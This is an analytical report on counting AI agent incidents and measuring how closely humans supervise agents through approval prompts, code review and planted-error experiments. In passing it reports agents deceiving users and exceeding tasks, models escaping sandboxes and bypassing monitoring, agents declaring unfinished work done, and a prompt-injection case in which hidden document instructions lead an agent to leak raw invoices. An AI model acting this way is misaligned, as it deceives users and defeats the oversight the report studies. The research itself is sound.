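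### What other collections count

The largest collection, with about 19,000 entries, is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

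Software gathers the OECD monitor's entries from news articles, and language models decide which articles describe an incident or a hazard. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. The hazards include an arms company's unveiling of a cruise missile and an Indian agency's funding of a surveillance satellite. Such entries don't show whether organisations supervise their software, though they may be reasonable for policymakers to follow. The monitor's rate of growth is also unclear, because its methodology page gives both about 10 and about 30 new entries a day.

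The AI Incident Database is compiled by people and accepts alleged harm and near misses as well as confirmed harm. It normally gives an event a single number, even when several outlets report it. In *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's editor Daniel Atherton (2026) counts 148 new entries from May to July 2026 and puts 11 of them in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Some of the 11 concern criminals using AI rather than careless deployment. A separate group of 19 covers errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, and many of those entries involve text that nobody checked.

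Atherton warns against using such groups to measure how often incidents happen. Many entries in this batch concern Kosovo because he noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. Other new entries concern events from years earlier, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Several notable agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff and will appear in the next batch.

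METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly took steps that clearly went against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent exceeded its task, and for deception. Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent's deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

METR took 18 cases from its own tests of what models can do. It picked these as the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, mostly about real use, and companies supplied two more anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

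None of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all if someone had applied it. This conclusion covered only cases that somebody had already caught, and METR warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or not reported. When METR's investigators later examined the July attack on Hugging Face, they found dozens of transcripts with false entries.

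In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. In each, a model had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox or trying to bypass monitoring. The total includes failed as well as successful attempts, and cases from tests as well as real use. In some tests, the companies were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

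Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) retold the Axios report as a story about behaviour that the companies encourage in internal safety tests, and did not mention that some cases came from real use.

A fifth collection, the *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), also uses public sources, but a security vendor, Enkrypt AI, maintains it. It covers disclosed events in which an agent was the actor, the target or a consequential source. It can therefore include an attack on a well-supervised agent, and it covers agents that drive vehicles as well as those that write code. Each entry must have a supporting source and a verbatim quotation.

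| Collection | What counts | Where cases come from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Coding agents misusing files, including flaws with no demonstrated effect | Mostly users' fault reports on GitHub | 290 |
| OECD | Harm involving AI, or a plausible risk of it | News articles sorted by language models | About 19,000 |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near misses involving AI | Reports chosen by editors | 148 new entries in three months |
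| METR | Agents knowingly acting against the user's intention | METR's tests, company documents and private reports | 44 |
| Mills | Behaviour that outside evaluators would call problematic | Unnamed sources | "Tens of thousands" |

Because the definitions differ, an event can belong in one collection but not another. The case of a lawyer who files invented citations belongs in the AI Incident Database but not in METR's list, because no agent acted against anyone's intention. A case in which an agent fakes its result in an ordinary capability test belongs in METR's list, but it would be an incident under the OECD's definition only if it also caused harm.

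### Why the counts do not give a rate

A rate needs a denominator, meaning the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. For AI agents that might be the number of tasks, sessions or actions. None of these collections comes with such a number, and their numerators depend on much more than how often agents fail. A simple way to see this is to write the number of incidents that reach the public as a product:

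reported incidents = tasks × chance of harm per task × chance someone notices × chance someone reports it

The count of AI incidents rises if people give AI systems more tasks, if each task is more likely to cause harm, or if people notice or report harm more often. According to RockCyber's *AI incident and benchmark trends*, which takes its figures from the annual AI Index, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. If the number of tasks doubled over the same period, and people noticed and reported harm as often as before, the chance of harm per task would have fallen by more than a fifth. Nobody can tell whether AI use became safer or more dangerous without knowing the number of tasks.

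The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share also depends on how much other AI news is published, so more stories about AI companies' share prices would lower it without making any system safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is more careful, and presents its results as patterns in media coverage.

The formula also shows how a careless organisation can look safer than a careful one. Suppose two companies each give their agents a million tasks. At the careful company, one task in 10,000 causes harm, and staff notice 80% of the cases. At the careless one, three in 10,000 cause harm, and staff notice 10%. If both publish everything they find, the careful company will report 80 of its 100 incidents, and the careless one will report 30 of its 300.

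Something similar may have happened in METR's list. Of its 24 cases from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports AI companies publish about new models) and three came from an OpenAI blog post. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic had published more detail about individual incidents, though its models may misbehave more often. Companies also change how much they disclose. Mother Jones reports that on September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six instances of concerning behaviour and said it would now report and investigate misalignment. Such reports would raise the public count even if OpenAI's agents behaved no worse.

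News coverage can inflate a count when one event is recorded several times. The OECD's software is designed to merge similar entries, but it adds articles to an existing event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event. This seems to have happened with Anthropic's test breaches. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) records unauthorised access to three organisations. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* also records access to three organisations, along with the changes Anthropic made afterwards. A third entry, the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), covers Anthropic's models together with those of OpenAI and Meta. Adding up the entries would count some breaches at least twice.

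A patient researcher can remove duplicates from an incident database, as Zhong and colleagues did, but cannot add failures that nobody noticed. Anthropic's test breaches might never have appeared in any database if the company had not searched its own records.

That search found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which makes it one of the few counts with a denominator. The rate is useful for judging Anthropic's hacking tests, but an ordinary business cannot apply it to its own agents, which have different tasks and are usually supposed to have access to live systems.

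The Axios figure has only a rough denominator. Sources told Mills that Anthropic and other companies each conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The published description would fit 20,000 incidents against 800,000 runs, which is 2.5%, or 80,000 against 200,000, which is 40%. Neither percentage would be a proper rate, because some of the incidents happened in real use, not in test runs. Even an exact percentage can mislead. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but the task in those runs was impossible without escaping.

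A better way to estimate a rate is to check every session in a set for misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* does this with 8,600 transcripts of real coding work. It uses AI judges to look for overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done, and evasion of monitoring, which means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. In a public dataset called SWE-chat, the judges found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. In the researchers' own coding sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%.

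Both samples have a denominator, but their rates differ by a factor of nearly 20 or more. The researchers may have used different models, given them different tasks or written clearer instructions. A company that wants to know its own rate would have to examine its own transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI developers to log incidents systematically. That would improve the count of incidents, but developers would also have to publish how many runs they had examined.

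### What organisations say about their checks

Surveys have a known number of respondents, so they can produce percentages, but how informative those percentages are depends on who answered and what they were asked. Gravitee, which sells software for managing and securing AI agents, surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff for its *State of AI Agent Security 2026*. It reported that 88% of organisations had experienced a confirmed or suspected security incident involving agents in the past year.

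The result includes suspected incidents, so an organisation could answer yes whether it lost its customer database or only investigated one odd alert and found nothing. The question also covers any incident during a year, which gives a company running thousands of agents many more chances to answer yes than a company running two. People who agree to answer a survey about agent security may be unusually worried about it or have had trouble already. Gravitee also benefits from a high number. These problems don't make the figure false, but it doesn't show that 88% of organisations have suffered harm from an agent.

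Hospitals provide better survey evidence, though it concerns predictive models, such as those that estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, and not agents. A model that works well in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients, so each hospital needs to check it on its own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used data on 2,425 hospitals from the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey to find out how many did.

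In one survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had used data from their own health system to evaluate a model's accuracy, and 44% had used such data to check for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to run these local checks. This suggests that money and expertise matter, and that hospitals lacking both may rely on the vendor's assurances.

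The hospital survey covers a clearly defined population, its question is about a specific practice, and the people who ran it had no product to promote. But a hospital could answer yes even if its evaluation was superficial, was never repeated or led to no action. The 61% is therefore closer to an upper limit on effective checking than an estimate of it.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in July 2024 for *The state of AI* (2025). Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. The survey predates the widespread use of agents. A manager's impression of what colleagues check is also weak evidence of what they do, although respondents had little reason to understate how much their organisations checked.

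Researchers can also examine what companies have published instead of surveying them. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with the developers. They found no published results of internal safety testing for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. This kind of audit doesn't rely on respondents' memories, and other people can check it against the same documents. However, it measures disclosure, so a developer that tests its agent thoroughly but keeps the results private gets the same entry as one that never tested its agent. A business choosing between the two products can't tell which one was tested either.

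## Usage records: how closely people supervise agents

Companies that sell coding agents can see from usage records how closely people supervise the agents, without having to ask them. The most detailed account comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. On its public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents, it could see only individual tool calls, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data, so Claude classified it.

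Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so there is often little time to interrupt.

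The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it was offering a choice between approaches, and in only 11% was it asking for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent is also unlikely to ask when it is confident but mistaken. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed to ask whether the volume belonged to the test copy but guessed instead.

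### Better supervision or less of it?

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have stopped approving each action and monitor the agent instead, and they may do this well because they have learned to recognize problems.

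An analysis by Anthropic found that people with more expertise in the subject of a session got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often, though the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, whereas more experienced customers interrupted the agent more often than newer ones. A session can count as a success even if the agent deleted something unrelated to the task.

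Experienced users may instead have stopped checking individual actions and now react only to obvious problems. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted that an agent would do what its plan said, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such a developer would still interrupt an agent that was clearly stuck. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

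The reasons for interrupting leave it unclear how closely users supervise agents. In 32% of interruptions, the user was correcting the agent or supplying technical context. In 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Some of the rest came from users who already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct the agent or add context in only about 3% of turns.

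The interruption rate can rise even while people stop the agent less often. Someone who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, which may not count as an interruption. Suppose a user refuses 3% of requests and the agent makes five requests per turn. The user would then refuse at least once in about 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵), more than the 9% in which experienced users interrupt.

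The experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic's comparison, published on February 18, 2026, covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions, a user had to average about five a day. Users this active may have auto-approved more from the start, in which case part of the trend reflects who kept using the tool rather than what they learned.

To judge how well people supervise agents, researchers would need to know the share of harmful actions that users stop in time, with and without approval prompts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 turns contain a harmful action and a user interrupts 90 turns. A user who interrupts without regard to harm would catch about one of the ten, while a user who knows what to look for could catch all ten. The interruption rate is 9% in both cases. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to identify the harmful turns without relying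 on the user's reaction, then check which ones the user interrupted and how soon. Following the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, would keep the results from being skewed by which users stayed.

API records suggest that people supervise agents less on harder tasks. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. On the other hand, Anthropic could not see any checks its customers made later. It classed 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, a small share, but about 8,000 actions in the sample.

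### Approving 97% of requests

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which suggested that many users were clicking through by reflex.

Users who approve nearly every request may be inattentive, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. An attentive user refuses those 10 and another 20 out of personal preference, while an inattentive user refuses 30 at random and probably approves all 10 harmful ones. Both users have a 97% approval rate. Most requests from a coding agent are for routine commands, so even a perfect supervisor would approve nearly all of them.

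Anthropic argues more convincingly from a comparison with plans, which the same product sometimes presents for approval before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently read some of what they are shown. But a plan contains many decisions, and a user can reject it over any of them. If a plan bundled 16 choices and the user had a 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject about 39% of plans without taking any extra care. Many objections to plans will also concern the design of the software rather than the danger of an action.

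The rise from 93% to 97% may have occurred because models improved and made fewer foolish requests, or because the two posts counted differently. However, many users had meanwhile turned off prompts for routine commands, which should have left a higher proportion of unusual requests. Attentive users would be expected to refuse a larger share of these, so the rise favours Anthropic's interpretation.

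The settings users choose are stronger evidence of how closely they supervise agents than their clicks are. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed everything run through a general-purpose tool such as Python, which is nearly the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

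The settings that products offer influence these figures. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users of OpenAI's Codex previously had to choose between frequent requests for approval and full access. Some people who chose full access might have accepted approval requests if these had been fewer and better chosen. When Anthropic gathered its autonomy data, new Claude Code users approved actions manually by default, so part of the move to automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they never chose.

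Anthropic used the two sets of figures to make different arguments. In February it described experienced users as active monitors and advised governments against requiring approval of every action. In August it described users as clicking through prompts reflexively, while announcing that an automated reviewer would replace most prompts by default. Both descriptions can be true, since a person may ignore prompts and still monitor the work. But Anthropic sells a product that asks people for approval less often, and both descriptions support that design.

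### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospitals faced a similar problem long before coding agents existed. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or an unsuitable dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

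*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined whether clinicians were justified in overriding prescribing alerts, which can't be determined from an approval rate alone. Clinicians had overridden about 53% of more than 157,000 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of those overrides against patients' records and judged about half appropriate. They considered 92% of the overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, but only 12% of the overrides of alerts about patients' kidney function.

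*Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (Wong et al., 2018) found that about 82% of 2,448 overrides were appropriate. Harm or potential harm from the drug followed at a rate of 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. At those rates, the inappropriate overrides accounted for more than half of the events, despite being less than a fifth of the total.

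So a high override rate can consist mostly of good decisions and still hide the few that matter most. The same could be true of approval prompts, but their raw approval rate is even less informative. A drug alert appears only when the software has detected a possible problem, whereas a coding agent in manual mode requests approval for most actions that change something. Approving 97% of those requests is therefore easier to defend than overriding 97% of drug alerts would be.

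The hospital studies also suggest a better method. Experts could review a sample of approved commands, checking what the user had asked for and what each command did, and judge whether approval was reasonable. They could then report the results by type of command, as Nanji and colleagues did for alerts, instead of as one overall figure.

### A company that doubled its output

Another check comes later, when a colleague reviews finished code before it is merged into the main codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to review at a mid-sized software company that was trying to produce much more code.

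In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, a 2.09-fold increase. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5-fold to AI.

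Total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. Human review became less common and thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The absolute numbers suggest that the changes in the first two rows were not caused by reviewers becoming careless. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

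This fits the account of attention as a limited supply better than it fits complacency. Reviewers did about as much careful work as before, but the amount of code grew faster. They also don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less carefully. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

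As review became thinner, the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, a noticeable change, though He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

It provides much less evidence about the quality of review. The merge rate measures how many changes pass review, so it can stay high because the code is good or because nobody is checking it. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Reverts could have stayed flat because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, because the lost human reviews had never caught much, or because faults were still in the code unnoticed.

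He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, developers produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They also checked whether developers had to clean up after merging their AI-written code. Within a week of merging, these developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem mainly to have been busier. The check would miss faults that a colleague repaired or that took months to surface.

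Colleagues also learn how a system works by reviewing changes to it. When they skip reviews, fewer people may understand the code well enough to repair a serious fault later, and a count of reverts can't measure that loss.

### Checking the companies' figures

Outsiders cannot repeat most of this work. He et al. have published their analysis code but not the company's data, and Anthropic collects, classifies and interprets its own data. Public code allows a partial check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures human review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub.

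About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a formal review from someone other than the author, and that share hardly changed over the period. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared once the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate dropped below 30%. That group's rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

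The public data therefore support a narrower claim than the company study does. Review seems to decline where a few people produce a great deal with AI, but not elsewhere. The researchers found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end and treat that as a minimum, so undetected AI use could have made the comparison less clear.

Harm is harder to check, but Anthropic looked for it in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had already flagged. Among those in which users approved actions manually, a model classified 6.3% as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. This is direct evidence that people who review an agent's actions sometimes approve harmful ones. The figure is not a rate for ordinary use, because the sessions had been flagged as suspicious, and it covers only accounts that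 had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

These records can't show what anyone read, but companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how long people take to answer requests, broken down by the length and risk of the request. A quick click on a familiar test command is little evidence of carelessness, but nobody can assess 40 lines of unfamiliar shell code in half a second.

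## Experiments on people who check AI

Experiments with planted errors can show whether people would recognise a bad request, which usage records cannot. Most such experiments with AI agents are small, and some measure speed or the quality of finished work instead of whether people catch errors.

### Whether a checker improves the result

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together. In over 95% of the combined systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

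The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, a measure that makes different kinds of score comparable:

g = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation within the groups

A small correction then allows for sample size. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 means a random result from the combination would beat a random result from the better partner alone about 44% of the time.

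When people were better at the task than the AI, the result reversed and the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

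Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so some errors may remain.

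A little arithmetic shows how a checker can make a good system worse. If the AI gets a share *a* of its answers right, the checker keeps a share *k* of those and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones, then:

accuracy with a checker = a × k + (1 − a) × c

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the checker corrects half of its mistakes, which adds 2.5 percentage points to accuracy. If the checker also overturns 3% of the right answers, accuracy drops by 2.85 points, so it would have been higher without the checker. As the AI improves, a checker can overturn fewer right answers before doing more harm than good.

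Scoring by average accuracy suits bird pictures, where every mistake matters equally. It suits agents less well, because refusing a harmless command may waste a minute, while approving the wrong deletion may destroy a company's database. A checker who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they catch the serious mistakes.

### Errors that look like finished work

Wrong AI advice misleads even doctors, who have more training in judgement than most people who use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 44 doctors in Pakistan, randomly divided into two groups. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

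The misled group scored about 73% and the other group about 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the misled doctors must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

Code can pass every visible test and still be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 36 people each received six short programming tasks and a coding agent to do them with. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it wrote code that failed the automatic checks, and in two it made a mistake that the checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

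Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 undetected mistakes, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at least 4 out of 5 in 79% of cases. That was nearly as confident as when they fixed one, so a manager could learn little by asking reviewers how sure they were.

Time spent was a better guide to whether participants fixed the mistake. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped those who missed the mistake. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the successful tasks, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures attention by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate the best reviewers as the least active.

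Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI did no better than those who rarely did. This agrees with the 2024 meta-analysis, in which people contributed most on tasks they were good at themselves.

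### Following the agent's path

Checking an agent that operates a web browser is a different problem, because the person has to follow a long series of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking such an agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and the person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

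In another task, the agent recorded that it had put three items in an online shopping basket. The participant believed this record, although the basket on the screen held only two. Participants in the second study often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart of that process was the least effective of three designs for helping them find errors. The most effective listed the requirements of the task, so that people could check the answer against them.

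Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested human supervision of AI agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. The paper appeared at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. It covers 16 tricks, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the visitor's data, or a false claim that an item has nearly sold out. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. They could show approval by letting the recording play, or disagreement by skipping it.

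When supervising, people were less likely to fall for the trick in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally likely in four and more likely in two, according to the researchers' table. In their text, the researchers write that people were less likely to fall for it in 14. Only about 11 people faced each trick in each condition, so one person's choice can change a result by about nine percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the supervisors. When the researchers had tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants supervising Operator avoided those 11 at least 90% of the time. On the five where Operator had left the decision to the user, their success rate ranged from 25% to 82% and averaged 54%.

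Participants also noticed manipulation less often while supervising, reporting none in 66% of supervised tasks compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. One of them later returned to the page, saw that the agent had picked a smaller size of rubbish bag, and said they would not have chosen it. Some avoided a trick without recognising it because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms it had not scrolled through. That habit can protect people from errors they do not understand, but only if the errors look unusual.

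### How often to check

People who check an agent's work only at the end may have to discard most of it, but checking every step can take as much effort as doing the job themselves. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), another CHI 2026 paper, treats this as a scheduling problem. Its model estimates how long it takes to confirm a result, find the first wrong step, correct it and redo everything after it. It then places checks to minimise the expected total time.

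In a simplified example, an agent takes ten steps of 20 seconds each and gets each step right 90% of the time. The chance of an error in the first five steps is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If there is an error, a check at the halfway point saves the agent from redoing the last five steps, which take 100 seconds. The check therefore saves about 41 seconds on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that.

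The researchers tested the model on 48 people who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking at the recommended points instead of only at the end cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

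The study measured time, so it provides little evidence on whether more frequent checks catch more errors. Most participants believed that the checks had reduced errors, but this was their impression rather than a measured result.

In the model, the value of a check also depends on how often the agent fails. In the simplified example, an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right has a 0.5% chance of an early error. The halfway check would save an average of half a second, and a user who cared only about time would skip it. Zhou and colleagues recognise that time is the wrong measure for a deleted file or a leaked message, and suggest studying compulsory checks before high-stakes actions. A deployer could include such losses in the calculation. If an early error would do damage worth ten hours of work, and a check would prevent it, a 0.5% chance of that error justifies spending up to three minutes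 on the check.

### What helps people catch errors

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of what an approval prompt should contain. The test uses actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor, and neither the file's name nor the recipient looks wrong.

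Eighty volunteers each received 12 requests, half of which would break the user's instructions. The volunteers were split into four equal groups. The first group saw a short description of the action, and the second also saw its exact details. The third saw all of this plus the user's original instructions and a full log. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but with the relevant events combined into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

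| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Organising it may have helped further, but after adjustment the difference between the last two groups could be anything from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The summary did not help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers with more information also refused more harmless requests, so part of the improvement may have come from greater caution.

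This seems to conflict with older findings on explanations. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI did together. The 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, which is an easier standard to meet than outperforming whichever of the two does better alone. The link is also exploratory, since studies that offered explanations may have differed in other ways.

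The content of the explanation probably matters. An AI system's reasons for its own answer are an argument for accepting that answer. Hossain and colleagues instead showed reviewers what the user had forbidden and what the agent had done, taken from a record the agent did not write. This let them compare the two without relying on the agent's account.

A display that helps people find errors faster can also make them overconfident. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster than with the original screen (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but a company that measured only review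 speed would have judged the new screen a success.

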